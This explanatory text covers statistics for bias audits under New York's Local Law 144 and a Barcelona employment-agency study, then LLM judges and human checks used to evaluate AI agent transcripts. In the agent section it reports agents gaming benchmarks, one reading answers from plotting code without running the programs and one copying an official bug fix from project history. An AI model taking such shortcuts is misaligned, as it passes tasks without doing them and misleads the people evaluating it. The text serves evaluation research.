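The Digital Services Act requires results to be broken down by one characteristic, the language of the content. New York City's Local Law 144 requires two, sex and race or ethnicity, for software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year, and must publish a summary of the results. A 2026 audit of Barcelona's public employment agency broke its results down by many more characteristics and found gaps along ones that the New York law doesn't cover.

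### The impact ratio

A New York bias audit doesn't measure how often a tool decides wrongly, so it needs no reference labels. It compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines a group's selection rate as the share of its applicants who move forward, and then

$$\text{impact ratio}=\frac{\text{selection rate of the group}}{\text{selection rate of the most selected group}}$$

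In the rule's invented example, 667 of 1,390 men (48.0%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47.0%) move forward, so the women's impact ratio is 0.98. A ratio of 1 means the two groups are selected at the same rate, but it doesn't measure whether the tool selects good applicants. A tool that picked applicants by lottery would get close to 1 for every large group.

Some tools give scores instead of selecting people. For these, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants. This can hide a gap if the employer's real cut-off is higher. Suppose a tool scores 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and half of each group is above the median, so the impact ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the top 100, of whom 70 are men and 30 are women, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.43.

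The auditor has to report the ratios by sex, by seven categories of race or ethnicity, and by the 14 combinations of the two. The rule doesn't require results by age, disability, hiring stage or type of job, and it doesn't require confidence intervals. It also sets no minimum ratio, so a tool can't fail the audit.

Readers tend to apply a threshold anyway. Under the *four-fifths rule*, US federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, though the agency that enforces employment discrimination law calls the rule "merely a rule of thumb". Britain's Department for Work and Pensions adopted the same threshold for its fairness assessment.

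### Small categories

The table adds 95% intervals to some of the rule's example figures. The first row compares women with all men, and the other rows compare each group with white men, who had the highest rate of the 14 combinations (215 of 412).

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Impact ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All women | 1,181 | 555 | 0.98 | 0.90 to 1.06 |
| Asian men | 321 | 167 | 1.00 | 0.87 to 1.15 |
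| Black men | 226 | 95 | 0.81 | 0.67 to 0.96 |
| Native American or Alaska Native women | 17 | 7 | 0.79 | 0.44 to 1.40 |

If $a$ of $n$ people in the group move forward, and $b$ of $m$ in the comparison group, the ends of the interval are

$$\frac{a/n}{b/m}\times\exp\left(\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac1a-\frac1n+\frac1b-\frac1m}\right)$$

An audit may well count every applicant a tool has assessed, in which case the ratio is exact for those applicants. But before using the tool again, an employer needs to know what the ratio would be among all the people it might assess. The confidence interval estimates a range for that ratio, using the assessed applicants as a sample.

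The bottom row has the only ratio below 0.8 in the rule's example, but it is very weak evidence of a gap. If one more of the 17 women had moved forward, the ratio would have been 0.90. Even if the tool selected everyone at the overall rate of 47.5%, seven or fewer of 17 would move forward 39% of the time. The ratio of 0.81 for Black men is better evidence of a gap, but a reader who checks only for ratios below 0.8, the four-fifths rule's threshold, would miss it.

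The rule partly addresses this by letting the auditor omit the impact ratio of any category with less than 2% of the data. The 17 women are 0.7% of the applicants, so the auditor could omit the only ratio below 0.8. The auditor must still publish the category's size and selection rate and justify the omission, so a careful reader could calculate the ratio.

But 2% is the wrong kind of limit, because precision depends on the number of people in a category, not their share of the data. In the rule's second example, which has 168 applicants, categories of four people are too large to leave out. One of these has a scoring rate of 75%, the joint highest, so the rate that every other category is compared with could have come from three people out of four. With a million applicants, an auditor could leave out a category of 19,000 people, even though its ratio would be very precise.

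### What employers published

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 and notices telling applicants about the hiring tool from 13. The other employers did not necessarily break the law. New York City's law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two companies with identical software can therefore have different duties, and each decides for itself whether the law applies. Some employers may also have done an audit but kept it private for fear of lawsuits. Wright and colleagues call a missing audit report "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell from it whether the employer broke the law. Nobody has a list of the tools the law covers that could serve as a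 sampling frame.

The 18 employers had posted 13 different reports containing 386 impact ratios, 96% of which were above 0.8. The Barcelona study incorrectly describes this as 96% of audits. The remaining 4% is about 15 ratios, so every one of the 13 reports could contain one.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues later collected 116 audits for *Auditing the Audits* (2025) and found at least one impact ratio below 0.8 in 53% of them. Every low ratio came from a breakdown by race or by race and sex together, so if the law had required only a breakdown by sex, no audit would have reported one. An audit with many small categories will often contain a low ratio by chance, so the 53% doesn't show that half the tools discriminate.

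Gerchick and colleagues also found more basic problems. In 54% of audits, at least one ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate. About 16% of the reports used "test data" instead of data from real applicants, and at least one auditor filled in the scores with a random number generator. Employers can also pool their data with other companies that use the same tool, so a reader often can't tell how much of the data in an audit came from the employer that posted it.

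Missing answers were a larger problem, as they were at the Department for Work and Pensions. In 83% of the audits, the tool had assessed people whose race or sex was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far this could move each ratio by assuming that all the unknown people belonged to one group and that the tool had selected either all or none of them. The rule's example has 250 such people. If they were all women, the women's impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.81 to 1.17. In the published audits that gave the number of unknowns, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The share fell to 28% under the less extreme assumption that the unknown people were spread across groups in the same proportions as the known ones.

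In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published a review of how New York City had enforced Local Law 144 up to June 2025. The review called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). His staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations where the city had found one, RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports. The city had particular trouble when employers did not disclose that they used AI or did not post an audit, according to a summary of the review reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025). These cases matter most, but a regulator that waits for complaints will rarely hear of them because applicants don't know that a tool screened them.

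The 17 possible violations can't be used to estimate a citywide violation rate, because nobody has a list of covered employers from which to draw a random sample. The city has promised to adopt most of the recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI sells these audits and produced a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected, so it stands to gain from stricter enforcement.

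### Barcelona's employment agency

Barcelona Activa, the city council's economic development agency, finds candidates for employers with vacancies. An analyst turns the employer's requirements into filters and keywords, searches a commercial platform called TalentClue, reads the resulting profiles and sends the employer a shortlist. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) analysed about 497,000 records of this process from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing one candidate with one vacancy.

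Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, an impact ratio of about 0.93. The difference was not statistically significant. The share of candidates whom analysts shortlisted shows a different pattern when vacancies are separated by pay and hours.

| Vacancies | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under €15,000 a year | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.010 |
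| €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |

Women did worse than men in competition for jobs, except for low-paid and part-time work, where they did as well. Among candidates aged 46 to 55, analysts shortlisted 10.4% of women and 13.3% of men. Women were also matched to vacancies that paid €1,147 a year less on average. A similar gap appeared in 15 of 20 sectors, so it doesn't arise only because women look for work in lower-paid fields.

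The agency's existing records contained all of this. More data would not have helped anyone who read only the total, as in the constructed example at the start, in which every region had the same error rate.

The shortlists may matter even if women end up with half the jobs, because those need not include half the good jobs. The total arguably measures what candidates care about, which is getting a job, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Hires are rare, and a difference of 1.7 percentage points would have been significant if the records contained more than about 3,300 of them. Barcelona Activa also does not systematically collect what happens after it sends a shortlist, so the recorded hires may come mainly from the employers that reported back.

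Galdón-Clavell's claim that an audit like New York's would have declared the system non-discriminatory goes a little too far. A New York audit might well have shown some gap, because the city's rule counts people who "move forward in the hiring process", which is closer to shortlisting than to hiring, and women were shortlisted less often than men in the first and last years of the data. It would not have shown that the gap was in full-time and better-paid jobs, because the law's categories do not include pay or hours. It also could not have tested the platform's own search, because the agency keeps no record of the profiles that TalentClue leaves out.

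### How far to trust the Barcelona figures

The ratios for pay and hours differ from 1 by far more than chance would explain, but it is less certain that they are below 0.8. If the middle salary band contains 100,000 records, half of them women's, the interval around 0.786 runs from 0.75 to 0.82. This interval is probably too narrow, because one candidate can appear in many records, so the records are not independent.

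The salary table must also leave out many records. Analysts shortlisted 11.89% of men overall, yet no more than 9.45% in any salary band. An average can't be higher than all of its parts, so men's shortlisting rate must have been higher for vacancies with no recorded salary. Nobody has published the ratio for those vacancies.

The records contain nothing about qualifications, skills or experience, so the gaps don't show that anyone treated women worse than equally suitable men. Galdón-Clavell accepts that the causes could lie with the candidates, the platform or the analysts. But the study rules out candidates' preferences as an explanation for the full-time gap, because analysts choose which candidates to match to a vacancy. That doesn't seem to follow, since an analyst might reasonably pass over someone whose profile asks for shorter hours.

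Only 285 records belong to candidates who gave their gender as non-binary or other, and analysts shortlisted ten of them, or 3.5%. The ratio of this rate to the rate for men is 0.295, with an interval from 0.16 to 0.54 if the records are independent. The estimate is imprecise, but the whole interval is well below 0.8. According to the study, the agency also forwarded none of these candidates to employers. This is much weaker evidence of a disparity, because the agency forwarded only about 0.5% of Spanish candidates, and at that rate a group of 285 records would include no forwarded candidates about 23% of the time.

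People aged 55 and over make up 15.6% of the city's labour force but are absent from the data. Perhaps they never registered, the agency's searches excluded them, or somebody removed them when preparing the file. No ratio can detect their absence, because a group with no records has no selection rate. Galdón-Clavell found it only by comparing the candidates with an outside survey of the labour force, which was in effect a check on the sampling frame.

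The choice of measure matters as well as the axis. The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell by about four fifths, from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to under 1.3 in 2022. But the overall rate also halved, from about 18% to 9%. With roughly equal numbers of men and women, the ratio of women's rate to men's rose from about 0.69 to 0.87, so women's relative disadvantage shrank by only a little more than half.

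### Gaps that appear by chance

An auditor who breaks the data down in enough ways will find a gap even in a fair system. At the usual 5% level, each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm when no gap exists. With 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64%, and with 58 it is 95%.

The Barcelona study compared women's share of matched candidates with their share of shortlists in 20 sectors and found significant changes in five. Chance alone would produce about one such result on average, and five or more less than 0.3% of the time. Most of the five are therefore probably real, but the count alone isn't enough to identify them. The study describes no correction for the number of tests. Its main results would remain significant under the simplest one, the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Their p-values are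 below 0.001, which is significant even with 50 tests.

Reporting only the worst gap is especially misleading, because the largest of a dozen noisy numbers is usually too large, even if each is unbiased. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, measured this effect with American census data. A technique meant to make a model fairer seemed to hurt the worst-hit combination of race and sex by 7.6 percentage points more than the population as a whole. But comparing two runs of the ordinary model that differed only in their random starting point gave a figure of 5.6 points, so most of the apparent harm was noise. Tomar recommends publishing such a baseline beside every rate.

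*Simultaneous intervals* deal with the problem directly. An ordinary set of 95% intervals allows each one a 5% chance of missing, whereas a simultaneous set allows a 5% chance that any of them misses. The rule's example compares 13 combinations of race and sex with white men. Bonferroni's correction replaces 1.96 in the formula with 2.89, and the interval for Black men widens from 0.67–0.96 to 0.62–1.05. It now includes 1, so an auditor who had no prior reason to single out Black men could not be confident of a gap. (A full correction would be wider still, because white men became the comparison group by having the highest rate.)

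Bonferroni is wasteful when groups overlap, since "women", "Black women" and "Black women under 30" share many of the same people and tend to err together. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, let the data determine how much correction is needed:

1. Draw a new dataset of the same size from the audit's records, at random and with replacement.
2. Measure how far each group's gap has moved from its original value, on a scale that stops small groups from dominating.
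3. Keep only the largest movement among all the groups.
4. Repeat this many times, and find the value $t^*$ that 95% of these largest movements stay below.

The lower limit for the gap in group $G$ is then

$$\hat\epsilon(G)-t^*\,\frac{\hat s(G)}{\hat P(G)^2}$$

where $\hat\epsilon(G)$ is the measured gap, $\hat P(G)$ is the group's share of the records and $\hat s(G)$ is the scale from the second step. Since even the largest error is below $t^*$ in 95% of cases, all the limits hold together. The scaling is essential. Without it, the wild swings of the smallest groups would set $t^*$ and every group would get a uselessly wide limit. With it, the correction for most groups shrinks with the square root of their size, as in an ordinary interval, and only very small groups get a much wider one. The guarantee is exact only in large samples.

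Simultaneous intervals suit an auditor who wants to certify that no group has a serious problem. To find groups that need a closer look, Cherian and Candès use a weaker guarantee, *false discovery control*, which limits the expected share of flags that are false. They tested COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, on 6,781 people in 58 overlapping groups defined by race, gender and age. The method flagged groups in which people who did not reoffend were labelled high-risk at least five percentage points more often than average. They set the limit at 10%, so if such an audit flags 20 groups, the auditor should expect at most about two of the flags to be wrong.

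They argue that a false flag does less damage than a false certificate of fairness. That is right if a flag leads to further investigation. If it led straight to a fine, the employer could fairly ask for the stricter guarantee.

### The smallest gap an audit could find

Corrections for chance make the opposite mistake more likely, because they widen the intervals and real gaps in small groups become harder to detect. An auditor can calculate beforehand how large a gap would have to be for the data to reveal it. The *minimum detectable gap* is usually the one that a test at the 5% level would find 80% of the time. For two groups of $n$ and $m$ people with selection rates near $p$, it is roughly

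$$2.8\sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\frac1n+\frac1m\right)}$$

For the 17 women in the rule's example, the audit could be expected to detect a disparity only if the tool selected about 17% of them or fewer, compared with 52% of white men, a gap of about 35 percentage points. A category would need about 320 applicants for the audit to reliably detect an impact ratio of 0.8, and only two of the 13 categories are that large.

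In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) make this calculation part of every audit. They tested it on invented patient records for 16 diseases, broken down by 15 characteristics, with known disparities built in. They measure a gap as the larger of the differences between groups in recall and in false positive rate.

| Characteristic | Average gap | Minimum detectable gap | Diseases with a significant gap |
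|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.27 | 0.60 | 11 of 16 |
| Food security | 0.19 | 0.16 | 16 of 16 |
| Age | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0 of 16 |
| Sex | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0 of 16 |

The smallest age group had about 30 people with the disease, too few for the audit to be expected to find a gap of 0.11. Readers who saw only the last column might conclude, without enough evidence, that the model treats all ages alike. The measured gap for race was larger than the one for food security but significant less often, again because the smallest group had few people with the disease.

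The minimum is only a rough guide. By this measure, there was too little data for 12 of the 15 characteristics, yet seven of those 12 had significant gaps in every disease. Roy and colleagues calculate the minimum from the smallest group, but the largest gap may be between two larger groups. The minimum is still worth publishing, because "no significant gap" means little unless the reader knows how large a gap would have been significant.

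### Axes fixed in advance

New York's law fixes the axes before anyone sees the data, so an employer with a bad result by race can't publish a table by region instead. Gerchick and colleagues cite a worry about "discrimination-hacking", in which auditors choose the data or model that gives the most flattering result. A fixed table makes this harder, though the freedom to pool data leaves some room for it. Fixed axes also limit the number of chance findings and let readers compare employers.

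But a fixed list can't reveal a problem that its writers overlooked or chose to leave out. According to earlier research that Gerchick and colleagues describe, the New York law omits age, disability and pregnancy partly because of industry lobbying. Developers also know which ratios the public will see, so they can adjust a tool until those ratios look good, regardless of how it affects older applicants. Tomar describes the general problem as fairness gerrymandering, in which a model looks acceptable on every characteristic in the report but harms a group defined by a combination of them.

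Planning significance tests in advance can leave a large gap untested, even in careful research. Roy and colleagues had planned tests only for their 15 single characteristics, but the largest average gap in their results, 0.70, was for race combined with insurance. They were right to report it without claiming it as a finding, and it may be mostly noise, since the group had about three positive cases. An auditor of a real hospital, however, would need to investigate it further.

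An auditor can get most of the benefits of both by splitting the records. If the auditor explores 60 breakdowns in a random half of the data and the system is fair, about three will look significant by chance. Testing only those three in the other half would produce an average of 0.15 false findings, while a real gap as large as the one for full-time jobs in Barcelona would almost certainly appear in both halves. All of a candidate's records have to go in the same half, or the same people could produce a result in one half and confirm it in the other. Small groups have too few records to split, so for them it is better to wait and test on the next year's records.

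This requires access to individual records that cover more than race and sex. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) point out that organisations grant access mainly on their own terms, and found in simulations that common ways of reducing or anonymising data can make measured gaps unreliable. An auditor who receives only a table of totals by race and sex can check the arithmetic but can't measure gaps by any other characteristic.

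A law could keep its required table and also require the auditor to search for gaps by other variables, such as age, pay and hiring stage, and to publish a list of every breakdown tried, including those that showed no gap. The Barcelona study names the characteristics it examined but omits combinations judged too small, without reporting how many there were. With a full list, readers could correct for chance themselves.

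## Transcripts of AI agents labelled by AI judges

An audit of an AI agent, unlike a New York bias audit, needs reference labels, because somebody has to judge whether the agent behaved as it should. An *agent* is a language model that works through a task by itself, for example by running commands, editing files and searching the web. Its *transcript* is the record of what it did. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, note that testing an agent can use between 100 million and a billion tokens (words or parts of words) per task. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 5,000 hours to read the smaller amount. Testers therefore have an LLM judge label the transcripts, and people check a sample of its labels.

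### Looking for flawed benchmarks

Mohl and colleagues used LLM judges to find flaws in *benchmarks*, the standard sets of tasks on which developers compare agents. They wrote four scanners, each a prompt for detecting one kind of flaw. The four flaws were that the agent could find the answer without doing the task, that its tools were broken, that it could pass by guessing, and that the task didn't make clear what form the answer should take. They ran each scanner with both GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored each transcript from 0 to 3. A score of 2 or more counted as a flag.

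Some of the flaws were obvious on inspection. In one task from CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, the agent was supposed to run three programs and report the labels in the final plot, but it read the labels in the plotting code and never ran the programs. In SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of software bugs to fix, an agent found the official fix in the project's history and copied it, including the comments.

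Such flaws are rare, so a simple random sample would contain few of them. The researchers instead stratified the transcripts by benchmark and scanner verdict, and aimed to review 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts per benchmark. They completed 742 reviews across the four flaws and weighted each by the number of transcripts it represented.

### Reading the sample without weights

A hypothetical example shows why the weights matter. Suppose a scanner flags 200 of 10,000 transcripts, or 2%. Reviewers read 25 flagged transcripts and confirm a problem in 20 of them. They also read 25 unflagged transcripts and find a problem in one. The scanner caught 20 of the 21 problems in the sample, so its recall seems to be 95%.

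But each flagged transcript in the sample stands for 8 others like it, counting itself, and each unflagged one stands for 392. The scanner therefore caught about 160 problems and missed about 392:

$$\text{recall}=\frac{20\times 8}{20\times 8+1\times 392}\approx 29\%$$

The 29% recall estimate is very imprecise because it depends mostly on one transcript. The Clopper-Pearson interval for one problem in 25 unflagged transcripts runs from 0.1% to 20.4%, or between 10 and 2,000 missed problems, so recall could be anywhere from about 7% to 94%. Reading more flagged transcripts would not narrow this range, because the calculation already treats the 160 problems in flagged transcripts as known. If reviewers read 400 unflagged transcripts and found 16 problems, the estimate would still be 29%, but the range would shrink to between 20% and 42%.

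### What the scanners caught

The same thing happened, less dramatically, in the real study. The unweighted figures below are a new calculation from its published counts.

| Flaw | Model | Problems flagged, of those in the sample | Unweighted recall | Weighted recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer available | GPT-5.4 | 52 of 62 | 84% | 70% | 58% to 84% |
| Answer available | Sonnet 4.6 | 32 of 62 | 52% | 42% | 33% to 53% |
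| Unclear answer format | GPT-5.4 | 14 of 20 | 70% | 25% | 13% to 51% |
| Unclear answer format | Sonnet 4.6 | 12 of 20 | 60% | 45% | 27% to 70% |
| Guessable answer | GPT-5.4 | 18 of 19 | 95% | 93% | 80% to 100% |
| Guessable answer | Sonnet 4.6 | 9 of 19 | 47% | 44% | 29% to 64% |
| Broken tools | GPT-5.4 | 9 of 10 | 90% | 74% | 42% to 100% |
| Broken tools | Sonnet 4.6 | 2 of 10 | 20% | 17% | 0% to 46% |

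For unclear answer formats, GPT-5.4 has the higher recall in the raw sample but the lower weighted recall, because each problem it missed represented about seven times as many transcripts as each one it caught. The two models' intervals overlap, so it's uncertain which is better at this, but 70% was clearly the wrong figure for GPT-5.4.

The intervals are wide mainly because recall depends on the number of real problems in the sample, not the number of transcripts. Mohl and colleagues calculated that they needed about 100 real problems for a usable estimate, but they found between 10 and 62, even though they deliberately looked where problems were likely. If one transcript in ten had a problem, a random sample would need about 1,000 transcripts to include 100 problems.

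The true uncertainty may be even greater. The intervals on the study's charts come from resampling its data. If the recall interval does too, a benchmark whose 25 reviewed unflagged transcripts were all clean would add nothing to its width, even though up to 11% of that benchmark's unflagged transcripts could have a problem.

The reviewers also saw the scanner's verdict before giving their own, unlike reviewers in the blind reviews used in lawsuits. A reviewer who knows that the scanner found nothing may look less hard, and every problem the reviewer then overlooks makes recall seem higher. In an earlier round, the reviewers labelled transcripts without the scanners' help, and GPT-5.4's recall for available answers was 53%, even though the researchers had tuned the prompt on those same transcripts. The two rounds used partly different benchmarks, so this is only weak evidence that the later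 70% is too high.

Many of the flags were wrong as well. Precision ranged from 12% for Sonnet 4.6 on broken tools to 69% for the same model on guessable answers. CORE-Bench leaves software uninstalled so that the agent has to install it, and GPT-5.4 often flagged the missing software as a fault. People can discard false flags as they check them, so Mohl and colleagues reasonably worried more about recall.

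A clean result also rules out less when recall is low. If a scanner catches a share $r$ of the problems, the upper limit on the problem rate after $n$ clean transcripts rises from about $3/n$ to about $3/(nr)$. The researchers assumed a recall of 50%, which they called conservative, and concluded that about 120 clean transcripts could rule out a problem rate above 5%. However, five of the eight recall figures in the table are below 50%. At a recall of 25%, ruling out the same rate would take about 240 clean transcripts.

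A scanner can flag only what the transcript shows. An unclear answer format may be visible in the task's instructions, but the scanner can miss a leaked answer if the agent never uses it. When the researchers planted the correct answers in some test tasks, the agents often ignored them and solved the tasks without them, leaving little sign of the leak in the transcript. The rates in the study therefore depend partly on which agents did the tasks, since an agent more prone to exploiting flaws could expose more of them in the same tasks.

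### Correcting many judge labels with a few human ones

Once people have checked a random sample, they can use it to correct the judge's results for all the transcripts. Let $J_i$ be 1 if the judge says that the agent succeeded in transcript $i$ and 0 if not, and let $Y_i$ be the human verdict. With $N$ transcripts, of which people check $n$ at random, the corrected success rate is

$$\hat\theta=\frac1N\sum_{\text{all}}J_i+\frac1n\sum_{\text{checked}}(Y_i-J_i)$$

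Suppose the judge passes 55% of 10,000 transcripts. People check 500 of them and find that the judge wrongly passed 20 and wrongly failed 5. The average correction is $(5-20)/500$, or minus 3 points, so the corrected estimate is 52%, with a margin of error of about 1.9 points. The 500 human labels alone would give a margin of 4.4 points, and people would have to label about 2,500 transcripts to get the same margin without the judge.

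The gain is large because the judge was wrong only 5% of the time about something that happens half the time. The gain can disappear when the behaviour is rare. If agents misbehave in 1% of transcripts and the judge is wrong in 1%, the corrections vary about as much as the human labels, so using the judge doesn't reduce the number of labels needed. For rare behaviour, this simple correction saves labels only if the judge makes mistakes less often than the behaviour occurs.

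The correction requires people to check a random sample of the transcripts the result covers. It works even if the judge is biased and nobody knows why it errs. If people check flagged transcripts at a higher rate, each difference $Y_i-J_i$ needs the same kind of weight as before.

### When the judge errs more for some agents

Checking a sample for every agent is expensive, so evaluators often measure a judge's false positive and false negative rates once and use them for every agent in the Rogan-Gladen correction, which Pinterest sometimes applies. This works only if the judge's error rates are the same on each agent's transcripts. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) works out how wrong the corrected result is when the rates differ.

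Let $s_0$ be the share of successes that the judge passes in the transcripts people checked, and $t_0$ the share of failures that it fails. For agent $a$, with true success rate $\theta_a$, the same shares are $s_a$ and $t_a$. With a large sample, the corrected rate is off by

$$\frac{(s_a-s_0)\,\theta_a-(t_a-t_0)\,(1-\theta_a)}{s_0+t_0-1}$$

Suppose two agents each succeed half the time, and the judge correctly fails 90% of failures for both. In the checked transcripts, it passed 85% of successes. One agent works in short, orderly steps, so the judge passes 95% of its successes. The other takes detours before succeeding, so the judge passes only 60%. If the 85% rate is used to correct both agents' results, the first appears to succeed 57% of the time and the second 33%. This can happen even if the judge isn't told which agent it is grading.

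Gaps of this size seem to occur in practice. Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of AgentRewardBench, a collection of web agents' transcripts with expert labels. Three judges recognised 84% to 88% of successes in the shortest third of transcripts but 18% to 48% in the longest third. Correcting each agent's score with error rates from the other agents gave results that ranged from 19 points too low to 10 points too high. Ameur and colleagues did not rerun this analysis, and they caution that length itself may not be the cause.

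Asking the judge several times and taking a majority vote can make the problem worse, because voting reinforces whichever answer the judge usually gives, right or wrong. If a judge recognises 84% of successes in short transcripts and 18% in long ones, the majority of three independent attempts would recognise 93% and 9%.

Another remedy is to measure the judge's errors separately for each type of transcript, but this takes many labels. In a simulation, Ameur and colleagues divided transcripts into 48 types by length, kind of task and use of tools. With 600 human labels, only 21% of the transcripts belonged to a type with enough labels to measure the judge's errors, and the estimated success rate was off by an average of 19 points. With 4,800 labels, the average error was still 8 points. When people instead checked a random 12% of each agent's own transcripts, the average error was about 2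 points.

They also simulated a contest between four agents 250 times. Reusing one pair of error rates never produced the right ranking, and its 95% intervals contained the true success rate less than 2% of the time. With random checks of each agent, the intervals contained the true rate 94% to 95% of the time. The data are mostly invented, and the protocol has not been tested with live judges and real agents. But the advantage of random checks comes from how the sample is drawn, so it should not depend on the details of the simulation.

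The scanners for flawed benchmarks had the same weakness. GPT-5.4, unlike Sonnet 4.6, misclassified ordinary conversations in Tau2-bench, a simulated customer service desk, and labelled an agent's polite answer about an order number as a leak. Both models flagged nearly every transcript from CVE-Bench for access to hidden answers, because the task in that benchmark is to look for hidden information. Mohl and colleagues sampled each benchmark separately, so their overall figures account for these differences, but they had too few reviews to measure recall well for any single benchmark.

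### Does a judge save human labels?

Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, compared two ways to use human labels. People can label a sample of a model's answers, or use their labels to measure a judge's error rates and let the judge label the rest. The tests used multiple-choice questions with known answers, which are much easier to judge than agent transcripts.

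For direct labelling, the strata were based on the model's self-reported confidence. Models are often badly overconfident, in one case by 60 percentage points, but as with Pinterest's risk score, this doesn't bias the estimate. On the text questions, GPT-5.5's true accuracy was 80.5%. With 200 labels divided among the strata in proportion to their size, the typical error was 2.5 points. A plain random sample would need about 260 labels to do as well. With the labels divided equally among the strata, the typical error was 4.6 points, no better than a plain random sample of 75. GPT-5.5 gave nearly all its answers with high confidence, so the equal split put most of the labels on the few answers with lower confidence.

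For the judge, let $\theta$ be the model's accuracy, $s$ the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and $\alpha$ the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The number of labels needed for a plain random sample, divided by the number needed to measure the judge's errors, is

$$\eta=\frac{\theta(1-\theta)(s-\alpha)^2}{\left[\theta\sqrt{s(1-s)}+(1-\theta)\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)}\right]^2}$$

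Using the judge reduces the number of labels needed if $\eta$ is above 1. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and the judge accepts 95% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. The judge is correct about 88% of answers, but $\eta$ is 0.65, so using it requires about 50% more labels than not using it. If the model were right half the time and the judge rejected 5% of right answers and accepted 5% of wrong ones, $\eta$ would be over 4.

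Eight models judged one another, which made 56 pairs. The judge saved labels in 6 pairs on the text questions and in none on a harder set with images. The best pair was GPT-5.5 judging the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, with a ratio of 1.45, or 31% fewer labels. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, while accepting every answer without reading it would have been right 81% of the time. Relying on Sonnet's judgments would take four times as many labels as direct labelling.

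The comparison favours the judge in two ways. It assumes that people can pick the ideal mix of right and wrong answers to label, although they can't know whether an answer is right until they label it. It also compares the judge with a plain random sample instead of the better sample stratified by confidence. The judge also costs money, so even in the six good pairs, using it was cheaper overall only if a human label cost more than a threshold, which ranged from $0.09 to $21.55.

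In another respect the comparison is unfair to the judge, because it tests only the method that estimates two error rates and divides by the difference between them. A simpler correction, which adds the average difference between human and judge, makes better use of the same labels. With Sonnet 5 judging GPT-5.5, it would be about as precise as the human labels alone, whereas the two-rate method costs four times as much as those labels. Choi and colleagues' result is a good reason to avoid the two-rate method when a judge accepts many wrong answers, but a weaker reason to avoid judges.

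### Intervals for auditors who look early

Human labels arrive one at a time, and an auditor who is paying for them wants to stop when the answer seems clear. An ordinary 95% interval isn't reliable when used this way. If the auditor checks it often enough, there is a good chance that it will miss the true rate at some point, and an auditor who stops at a striking result is likely to stop then. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 audits of up to 3,000 transcripts each and recalculated the interval after every transcript. The ordinary interval contained the true rate at every check in only 53.5% of the audits.

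A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals that has at least a 95% chance of containing the true rate at every look. In the same simulation it did so in 99.5% of the audits. The usual construction imagines a gambler who starts with £1 and bets against a candidate rate $m$. If $Y_i$ is 1 when reviewers find a problem in transcript $i$ and 0 otherwise, the gambler's money after $t$ transcripts is

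$$E_t(m)=\prod_{i=1}^{t}\left[1+\lambda(Y_i-m)\right]$$

where $\lambda$ is the size of the bet. Take a candidate rate of 10% and $\lambda=2$. Each problem multiplies the money by 2.8, and each clean transcript multiplies it by 0.8. If the true rate is 10%, the game is fair, since $0.1\times2.8+0.9\times0.8=1$. In a fair game, the probability of *ever* turning £1 into £40 is at most 1 in 40, however long the gambler plays. So if the money reaches £40, the auditor can discard the candidate. A second gambler bets in the other direction, and the two together give an error of at most 5%. The interval consists of all the candidates that neither gambler has beaten.

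If reviewers find problems in 5 of the first 10 transcripts, the gambler has £56, which is enough to rule out a problem rate of 10%. If they find 4, the gambler has £16, which is not enough. A Clopper-Pearson interval for 4 problems in 10 would exclude 10%, but it is valid only if the auditor decided beforehand to review ten transcripts.

Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, combine confidence sequences with LLM judges to reduce the number of human labels needed. Their method uses past labels to estimate where the human verdict is hard to predict and sends those items to people more often, which is Neyman allocation again. They tested it on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two chatbot answers, by estimating how often one model's choices matched the human choices. To get an interval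 10 points wide, the method needed about 870 human labels on average, 21% fewer than the roughly 1,100 needed by the best existing method.

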